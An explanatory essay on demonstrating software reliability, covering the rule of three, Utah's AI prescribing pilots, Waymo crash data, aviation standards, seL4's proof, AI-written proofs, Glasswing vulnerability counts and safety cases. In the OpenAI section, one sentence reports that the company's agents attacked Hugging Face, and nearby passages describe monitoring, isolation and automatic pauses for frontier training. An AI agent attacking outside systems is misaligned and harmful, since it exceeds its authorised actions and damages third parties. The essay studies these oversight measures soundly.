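Suppose the airline tests the booking agent on $n$ requests and sees no failures. The agent may be perfect, or the airline may have been lucky. If the agent's true chance of failing on a request is $p$, and requests are independent, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. With 95% confidence, the airline can rule out every $p$ that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-np} = 0.05$ gives the highest rate it cannot rule out:

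$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate the airline wants to rule out | Requests without a failure (95% confidence) | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 4 million (the passport-leak target) | 12 million | 33 years |

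One failure during the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so 3,000 requests with one failure support a claim of only about one failure in 630 requests.

The test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000, which is about 28 times lower than the rate the airline wants to claim.

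### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages, with physicians checking less at each successive stage. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

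If the first stage produced no bad prescriptions, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%. A second stage with no bad prescriptions would lower the limit to 0.6%. So when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, even a perfect record would be compatible with a bad prescription for one patient in 33.

A perfect record also seems unlikely if every disagreement with a doctor counts as a failure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is about 2%. But doctors also disagree with each other. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals,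 and that either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The apparent failure rate is therefore 9% if only the first physician's judgement counts, and 3% if approval from either physician is enough.

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, but a doctor reviewing 100 cases can learn much more. Suppose the system recommends a suitable cream but overlooks an allergy that happens not to matter for that cream. The prescription is fine, but the doctor has found a weakness that could harm a later patient. Near misses like this can justify stopping a pilot before anyone is hurt. They are less useful for finding problems that depend on conditions none of the early patients have. If a dangerous combination of conditions affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 94% chance that it won't appear among the first 600.

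Utah has also limited the harm a failure can do. Nolla Health's system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. A 0.6% limit might be acceptable for that system. It would be much less reassuring for Doctronic's, which covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If each patient renewed one drug, those 1,250 patients would average fewer than seven per drug.

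### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli calculated what the same approach would require for flight control. If the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, the average time between failures must be about ten billion hours. A tester with one unit would wait that long, on average, to see one failure.

| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
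|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that projects can rarely afford to test more than ten units. Their test times are also minimums, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Showing the rate with 95% confidence from a test without failures would take three times as long. Engineers can't shorten the test by measuring several versions of the program separately and multiplying their failure rates, since the versions don't fail independently.

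Software may still be that reliable even if testing can't demonstrate it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, distinguishes the reliability that engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system enters service. The safety records of recent airliners had supported engineers' earlier claims about them. But equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, and nobody could have told the two cases apart by testing to the required level.

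### Repairing faults and extrapolating

When a test reveals a failure, programmers can repair the fault that caused it. If reliability improves steadily with each repair, engineers might predict when the program will reach its target reliability instead of testing until it does. Statistical methods for making this prediction are called *reliability growth models*.

Butler and Finelli applied a reliability growth model to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight-control target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to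 appear. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend continues for eleven powers of ten beyond the data.

Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one makes less difference. Littlewood gives figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures, the total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 seconds, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

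The models have a second weakness, which matters even for modest targets. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the record from before the repair places no limit on how often that fault will cause failures. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last repair. If the booking agent makes a voucher mistake at request 2,900 of a 3,000-request test, the airline can add the missing rule, but it has to restart the count of failure-free requests from zero.

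### Slow programs and fast tests

Very high reliability is easier to demonstrate when a program receives few inputs in use and a tester can run them quickly. Let $K$ be the number of inputs per hour in service, $t$ the length of the mission in hours, $P$ the permitted chance of failure during the mission, and $R$ the time each test takes. Butler and Finelli's expected test time is

$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}.$$

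If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is again one in a billion for ten hours, the times are:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 16 months |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli consider the lower rows optimistic, because slow systems usually do more work on each input, and a tester must also check whether each answer is right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that checking can take most of the time. A simple automated setup tested 320 cases per second on each processor core, but could have run about a million per second without the checking. Even so, a 32-core computer could test every possible input of a small control program within a day if the program took only 27 bits of input (about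 134 million combinations). Such a test removes the need to estimate how the program behaves on untested inputs, though its requirements may still be wrong.

The booking agent can't be tested exhaustively, because customers can write anything. But the airline can run many copies at once against simulated customers. If a conversation takes a minute, 1,000 copies could finish the 12 million conversations of the passport-leak test in about eight days instead of 33 years. An ordinary program could check whether a passport number had left the system. Checking whether the agent made the right exception for a bereaved customer would be much harder to automate. Both tests would also need simulated customers who behave like real ones, including the dishonest ones.

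### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, but an assessor usually has other reasons to expect a program to be good or bad. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results.

A vague prior barely helps. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a simple Bayesian argument to show that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, an assessor can claim only a 50:50 chance of another $t_0$ hours without one. To see why, treat every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is then

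$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t},$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, $t_0$ has to be about ten billion hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different route.

Stronger prior evidence can greatly shorten the test. Suppose the airline has inspected the booking agent's access controls and is 90% sure that the agent meets the leak target of one in four million. If the agent misses the target, the airline thinks a particular mistake in the controls would cause a leak once in 100,000 requests. After 300,000 requests without a leak, the airline's confidence that the agent meets the target rises to 99.4%. The rule of three would have required 12 million requests without a leak for 95% confidence.

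However, that result depends heavily on the airline's assumption about how often the mistake would cause a leak. If it would instead cause one in a million requests to leak, the same clean test raises the airline's confidence only from 90% to about 92%. Such an agent would leak four times as often as the target allows, but a test of 300,000 requests can hardly distinguish it from a good one. Bayesian methods are therefore useful when a program is likely to be either very good or noticeably bad, but they can't make a short test strong evidence against a failure rate just above the target.

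The evidence behind the prior may also be weak. Littlewood points out that surprisingly little data exists on how reliable software is when teams follow a particular development process. Even good data would give only an average for that process, and the program in question could be worse.

Littlewood's example is the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code. The tests were not statistically representative of real demands, and some of the most complex code could not be analysed. Experts used their judgement to combine the evidence, and agreed that it supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands but not the original target of one in 10,000. One in 1,000 proved to be enough after a review of the whole plant's safety.

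Sizewell also had a much simpler hard-wired backup, and Littlewood shows how such a design could support a stronger claim. Suppose testing shows that the main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and a mathematical proof leaves only a 1% chance that the backup has any fault at all. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is faulty, then even in the worst case, where a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does, the chance that both fail is

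$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}.$$

Testing that claim directly would require three million demands without a failure. The independence assumption here is easier to defend than the assumption that two complex programs fail on different inputs, but someone still has to justify the 1% figure.

### How many miles are enough?

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

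$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Some comparisons with human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before companies released the cars to the public. Another article from their employer, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), suggested that accurate figures might have to wait until many of the cars were already on the road.

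Waymo has now driven enough miles to test that suggestion. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, which compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. EVwire gives the estimated number of crashes avoided. Together with the percentage differences, those estimates imply roughly how many crashes there were.

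| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Implied number for human drivers | Implied number for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | 373 | 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | 862 | 155 |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in those areas. Luck can't explain a gap between 48 and three, and even allowing for chance, the reduction in serious crashes is probably more than 80%. A bigger worry is whether the human comparison is fair, since Waymo did the analysis itself and has to estimate how people would have done on the same roads.

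The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, about 2.4 people would die in 220 million miles of human driving. If deaths occurred independently, there would be a 9% chance of none, so even a record with no deaths would not show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. At more than four million miles a week, Waymo should have passed 275 million miles by about July 2026, but that total would support Kalra and Paddock's claim only if nobody died. The national rate is also a poor standard for city taxis, because it includes motorways and country roads.

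Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but driverless cars could have a different mix of minor and fatal crashes from human drivers. The figures also omit failures that don't cause crashes. When Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during the power cut of December 2025, the figures would not have included a stopped car that nobody hit.

Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion as long as accident-free driving is the only evidence (quoted in a mailing-list discussion by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strigini adds that the calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Driverless cars and AI agents usually change, and so does the way people use them.

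### When tests do not resemble use

Test results predict the failure rate only for the mix of inputs tested. Suppose the booking agent mishandles 1% of voucher requests and handles every other request correctly. In a quiet month, one request in 1,000 involves a voucher, so a 3,000-request test would include about three of them. The agent would have a 97% chance of passing without a failure, and the airline would then conclude that it fails on at most one request in 1,000. If half of all requests involve vouchers after the strike, the agent will fail on one request in 200.

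Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the recorded one, not merely similar. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never appears in the supplier's records but occasionally appears at a customer's site, the records give the wrong reliability estimate even though the two sets of inputs match almost perfectly.

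Reliability may also depend on conditions that nobody thought to record. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Millions of failure-free hours with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence.

Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost every real test of an agent, since no two months of customer messages are identical. A more practical approach is to test important kinds of request separately. If the airline tested 3,000 voucher requests, it would almost certainly detect an agent that fails on 1% of them. It could also estimate how a strike would affect the overall failure rate by changing the proportion of each kind of request. But this helps only with kinds of request the airline has thought of.

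The calculation also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the airline relies on complaints, it will miss overpayments that customers don't report. If it notices only half of all failures, 3,000 requests without a known failure would support a limit of one failure in 500 requests, not one in 1,000.

### When the system changes

Pan and colleagues warn that a change to an agent's model or tools can invalidate earlier results. If the airline updates its agent every month, each version handles about 30,000 requests. Even if a version never fails, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. The airline would have to keep the same version for 33 years to show through ordinary use that it meets the passport-leak target.

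Discarding all the old evidence after a change would often be too cautious. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, for example, probably doesn't affect refunds. But the airline then has to show which parts a change can affect, which is difficult for a language model because a small change in wording can alter behaviour elsewhere. Waymo has the same problem with its 220 million miles. It kept developing its software while it collected them, so the total is good evidence about its past performance but weaker evidence about the next version.

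Regulators can also lose track of changes. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warned about this in relation to Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. Once an AI system is accepted, its supplier may be able to change it significantly without the initial level of scrutiny. The results from the pilot's first 1,250 patients would then apply only to an earlier version of the system.

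### When failures cluster

Pan and colleagues examined whether failures in the field are as independent as the formulas assume, using California's records of test cars dropping out of autonomous mode. For each company, they used the miles driven and a steady trend to calculate the expected number of events each month, then scored how far the actual counts scattered around those expectations. Independent events would give a score of about 1, and a higher score means that events bunched together or that conditions varied from month to month.

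| Company | Scatter | Estimated change in events per mile, each month | Clear trend after allowing for scatter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2% | No |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −14% | Yes |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +1% | No |

For Waymo, the extra scatter makes the estimated trend about 1.4 times as uncertain as it would be if the events were independent. Its cars seemed to be improving slightly, but once this uncertainty is included, the trend can't be distinguished from chance. The data end in 2019 and record when cars left autonomous mode, not when they crashed. Pan and colleagues can't tell whether the bunching came from changes in the fleet, the routes or something else.

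A test without failures is also weaker evidence when failures come in bursts, because the rule of three then limits only the rate of bursts, and each burst may contain many failures. Suppose that whenever the booking agent's fare data go out of date, the agent gives ten customers the wrong refund before anyone corrects the data. A test of 3,000 requests without a failure then supports an upper limit of one burst per 1,000 requests, or one wrong refund per 100.

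## What assurance involves and what it costs

Even a very long test gives little evidence about situations nobody thought to simulate, so the airline also needs other kinds of evidence before it relies on the booking agent for anything serious. Engineers call the work of producing such evidence *assurance*. Besides testing, it can include strict control over how people write the software, mathematical proof, and a written argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. Assurance is separate from making a system reliable, though people who look hard for evidence usually find faults to repair.

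### How aviation controls software development

No practical test can show that an airliner's software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, so regulators also examine how the manufacturer produced it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst failure it could contribute to, and sets objectives for each level. One objective is that developers can trace code back to a requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

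| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, separately |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires many more independent checks and stricter testing of the code. Suppose the refund tool pays if the agent has confirmed the customer's identity and the fare is refundable, or if a manager has approved the payment. A single test that triggers a payment can run every statement. Testing both outcomes takes a second test, in which the tool refuses to pay. At Level A, the tester must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome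 on its own, which takes at least four tests. Trying every combination of conditions would take eight. With ten conditions, Level A would require at least 11 tests, and trying every combination would take 1,024.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, evaluated this stricter test on a program that controlled a satellite's orientation. The test took about 40% of the total testing time and found important errors that tests based on the requirements had missed. The study covers only one program, and testing is only part of a project's cost. Companies rarely publish how the total cost of a Level A project compares with that of a Level B one.

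DO-178C doesn't give a failure rate for the finished software. Ashmore considers the large amount of safety-critical software in use to be evidence that process standards work, but shows how the missing number can mislead engineers. Suppose a system fails if a mechanical part fails, which has a probability of one in 100,000, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails one time in 100. Analysts often give the program an implausibly low failure rate, such as $10^{-31}$, so the single mechanical part appears to be the weak point. If the evidence supports only one failure in 100 for the program, the program and backup fail together with probability

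$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-4},$$

which is ten times the risk from the mechanical part. The company would have been improving the wrong component.

The airline could apply most of these rules to its refund tool but not to the language model, because nobody can trace one of the model's billions of internal numbers to a requirement.

### The Space Shuttle's software

The Space Shuttle's flight software shows how few errors careful development can leave. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes the Houston group that maintained its 420,000 lines of code with 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year. Each of the last three versions had one known error, and the last 11 versions had 17 in total. Commercial software of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. Even at one defect in 10,000 lines, NASA's estimate for an exceptionally good process, each version would have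 had 42.

The group separated the people who wrote the code from the people who tried to find errors in it. When someone found an error, the group asked how it had been missed and looked for similar errors elsewhere. The group wrote detailed specifications. One change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, affected only 1.5% of the program, or 6,366 lines, but its specification ran to 2,500 pages.

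The budget comes to about $83 per line per year, most of it spent on keeping a working program correct. The Shuttle software also did a fixed job for a customer willing to wait for changes. An airline that updates its agent every month could not easily work this way.

The process did not catch everything. NASA called off the first launch attempt, in April 1981, because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main ones. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, traces the problem to a small error in the timing between the main computers and the backup, which ran separately written software. The error appeared on about one start-up in 67.

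### What it took to prove seL4 correct

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a large program, which testing cannot. The best-known proof for a working system is that of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the program that controls the computer's memory and decides what other programs may do). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows.

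They first described the kernel's behaviour in a mathematical language. They then proved that a more detailed design behaved as this description allowed, and that the C code behaved as the design allowed. A program called a proof assistant checked every step, so reviewers don't have to follow the argument line by line. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C.

| Work | Person-years |
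|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Proof tools and methods that other projects can reuse | 9 |

If a person-year costs $200,000, the kernel and its own proof cost about $300 per line, or $510 including the tools. The proof took five times as much work as the kernel. It exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through testing and use.

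The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), about 600 lines of low-level code and the code that starts the machine all worked correctly. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed most of the dependence on the compiler by checking the machine instructions against the C code. But the proof still doesn't show that the specification describes what users need, or that an attacker can't learn secrets by timing the kernel's operations.

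seL4 is also very small. Even if the cost per line stayed the same, proving a program of a million lines correct would take almost 1,300 person-years. The cost per line probably would not stay the same.

### Why costs rise faster than size

Boehm (1981), in *Software Engineering Economics*, estimated how the effort of developing software grows with its length. For software that has to work within tight constraints, such as a control system, the formula is

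$$\text{effort in person-months} = 3.6 \times (\text{thousands of lines})^{1.2}.$$

Doubling the length therefore multiplies the effort by 2.3, and a program ten times as long takes about 16 times the effort. The data are old, and modern tools have changed how much a programmer can do in a month. But the reason for the exponent remains, because the parts of a larger program can still affect each other in more ways.

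The proofs needed for formal verification can grow much faster than the statements they prove. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in several large projects, including seL4, and found that proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. A statement twice as long needed about four times as much proof. A team can avoid some of this growth if it can divide the program into parts and prove each one separately.

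Changes take a lot of work for the same reason. Klein and colleagues describe one that affected less than 5% of seL4's code but broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

### The price of another nine

Demonstrating reliability also costs more with each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, even when the program stays the same size. By the rule of three, each additional nine takes ten times as many runs without a failure, and every run costs money.

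AI agents can be expensive to run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that price, running each of the 191 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used five times on 15 models would cost about $26,000, not counting additional runs with reworded requests or broken tools.

The booking agent's tests might cost more or less than $1.84 each, but the figure is good enough to compare the price of each nine with what it saves. Suppose that every failure costs the airline $100 and that the agent really does improve to the rate in each row:

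| Success rate | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Cost of the runs | Yearly saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | $550 | |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | $5,500 | $328,500 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $55,000 | $32,850 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | $550,000 | $3,285 |

The test in each row costs ten times as much as the one above, and the savings are a tenth as large. If the agent stayed the same, the savings from the fourth nine might cover the cost of its test in under two years. If the airline updated the agent every month and repeated the test each time, it would spend $660,000 a year to protect savings of about $33,000. These figures leave out the cost of finding and repairing the faults, which may well be greater.

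A mistake in this kind of work can reasonably be assumed to cost on the order of a hundred dollars. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Legal costs and bad publicity probably came to much more.

The test for passport leaks needs 12 million conversations and would cost about $22 million. If each leak costs $50,000, reducing leaks from one a year to one every eleven years saves only about $45,000 a year. An airline that looked only at its own losses would not pay for that test. It might take leaks more seriously if it counted the harm to passengers, but it would still do better to find cheaper evidence, for example by inspecting the few lines of code that control access to passport files.

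Monitoring an agent also costs money because it takes extra computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at about 20% during development.

### Proofs written by AI

Much of this cost is skilled labour, so AI could reduce it greatly. Writing proofs suits AI especially well because a proof assistant rejects any invalid step. A company therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, and can let it make any number of attempts.

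Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The rate was 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the reasoning. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were short, but success rates are rising so quickly that these results are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

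AI has also done proofs for at least one real library. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The proof did not require the years of human work that seL4's did.

But a program that left all its data uncompressed could satisfy the same theorem. The theorem covers one thing people want from a compression library, and somebody has to identify the others. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean Proved This Program Was Correct; Then I Found a Bug*, tested the new library with a huge number of generated inputs. Gopinathan found no bugs in the verified code, but did find a memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash the program through a part that nobody had verified.

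Models can draft specifications as well as proofs. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues asked models to write the code, the specification and the proof for 189 small programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code 61% of the time and an adequate specification 51% of the time, but a valid proof less than 4% of the time. Newer models are much better at all three. The proof is still the easiest to check, because a computer can do it. Ye and colleagues could grade the specifications because they already had good ones to compare them with, but the airline doesn't. If a model writes a specification that says customers get the full fare back in cash, another model can prove that the refund tool does exactly that, but someone at the airline still has to notice that the rule is wrong for vouchers.

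AI should therefore make proofs much cheaper where people can state precisely what they want, as with the refund limit but not with "treat bereaved customers fairly". As proofs get cheaper, more of the remaining cost will come from deciding what to prove.

### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

AI is already very good at finding security flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and software companies its strongest models to search for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November it stood as follows:

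| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the original software | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The stages aren't strictly sequential, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside review, and some of those may be false alarms.

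The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 217, with only 15 new ones since early September, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were with maintainers and that Anthropic had yet to report 193. The ledger also held 1,654 duplicates.

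Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes and Anthropic counted 629. VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's figure includes fixes by maintainers who never answered its report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain its harsh tone. Still, on either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

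Human judgement is the slow step. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The company now lets maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which moves some of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine still awaited a verdict.

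Cornelißen's own much smaller project suggests that verifying findings before reporting them helps. It did this for all 120 of its findings, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But it is easier to check 120 flaws than 38,000 candidates, and maintainers may simply find a few reports easier to deal with.

### When the repair causes the outage

As AI tools uncover more flaws, organisations hurry to patch them before attackers can use them, which can cause new faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the FAA and the National Security Agency within days of each other. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that several problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*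 (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials also warn about the risks of hurried patching.

The risk of an outage rises with the number of patches as well as with haste. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then about 6% with 60 fixes and 70% with 1,200, even if the engineers are as careful as before. If they also skip tests to save time, the chance is higher.

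This plausibly explains some of the November outages, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them. The US government found no sign that the outages were linked. Slower patching isn't obviously the answer, because leaving known flaws open can be more dangerous than an occasional outage. AI could help by testing patches as well as finding flaws, but so far it has reduced the work of finding flaws much faster than the work of fixing them.

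### How a safety case works

A company that has gathered test results, proofs and inspection reports still has to explain why they show that the risk is acceptable. It can do this in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British industries such as offshore oil have used safety cases for decades.

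A very short one for the booking agent might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the airline's chat service, with the current model and tools, the agent leaks passport details at most once in four million requests |
| Argument | To leak a passport number, the agent must first obtain it and then send it out. It has no permission to open passport files, and a filter blocks outgoing passport numbers |
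| Evidence | An inspection of the permissions, tests of the filter, and a report from specialists hired to attack the system |

Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge it. For example, a reviewer might point out that a customer could upload a photograph of a passport during the chat. The agent would then have the passport number without opening a file, so only the filter would protect it, and the filter may not recognise a number inside an image. This gap would be hard to see from test results, even if many tests had passed.

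A safety case can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "reliability case", which has to list the changes that require new evidence. If the airline gave the agent a tool for reading images, the filter would need new tests even though nobody had changed the filter itself.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI moved in this direction after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It called full safety cases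 an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

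OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company combines several safeguards, such as isolation and monitoring, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

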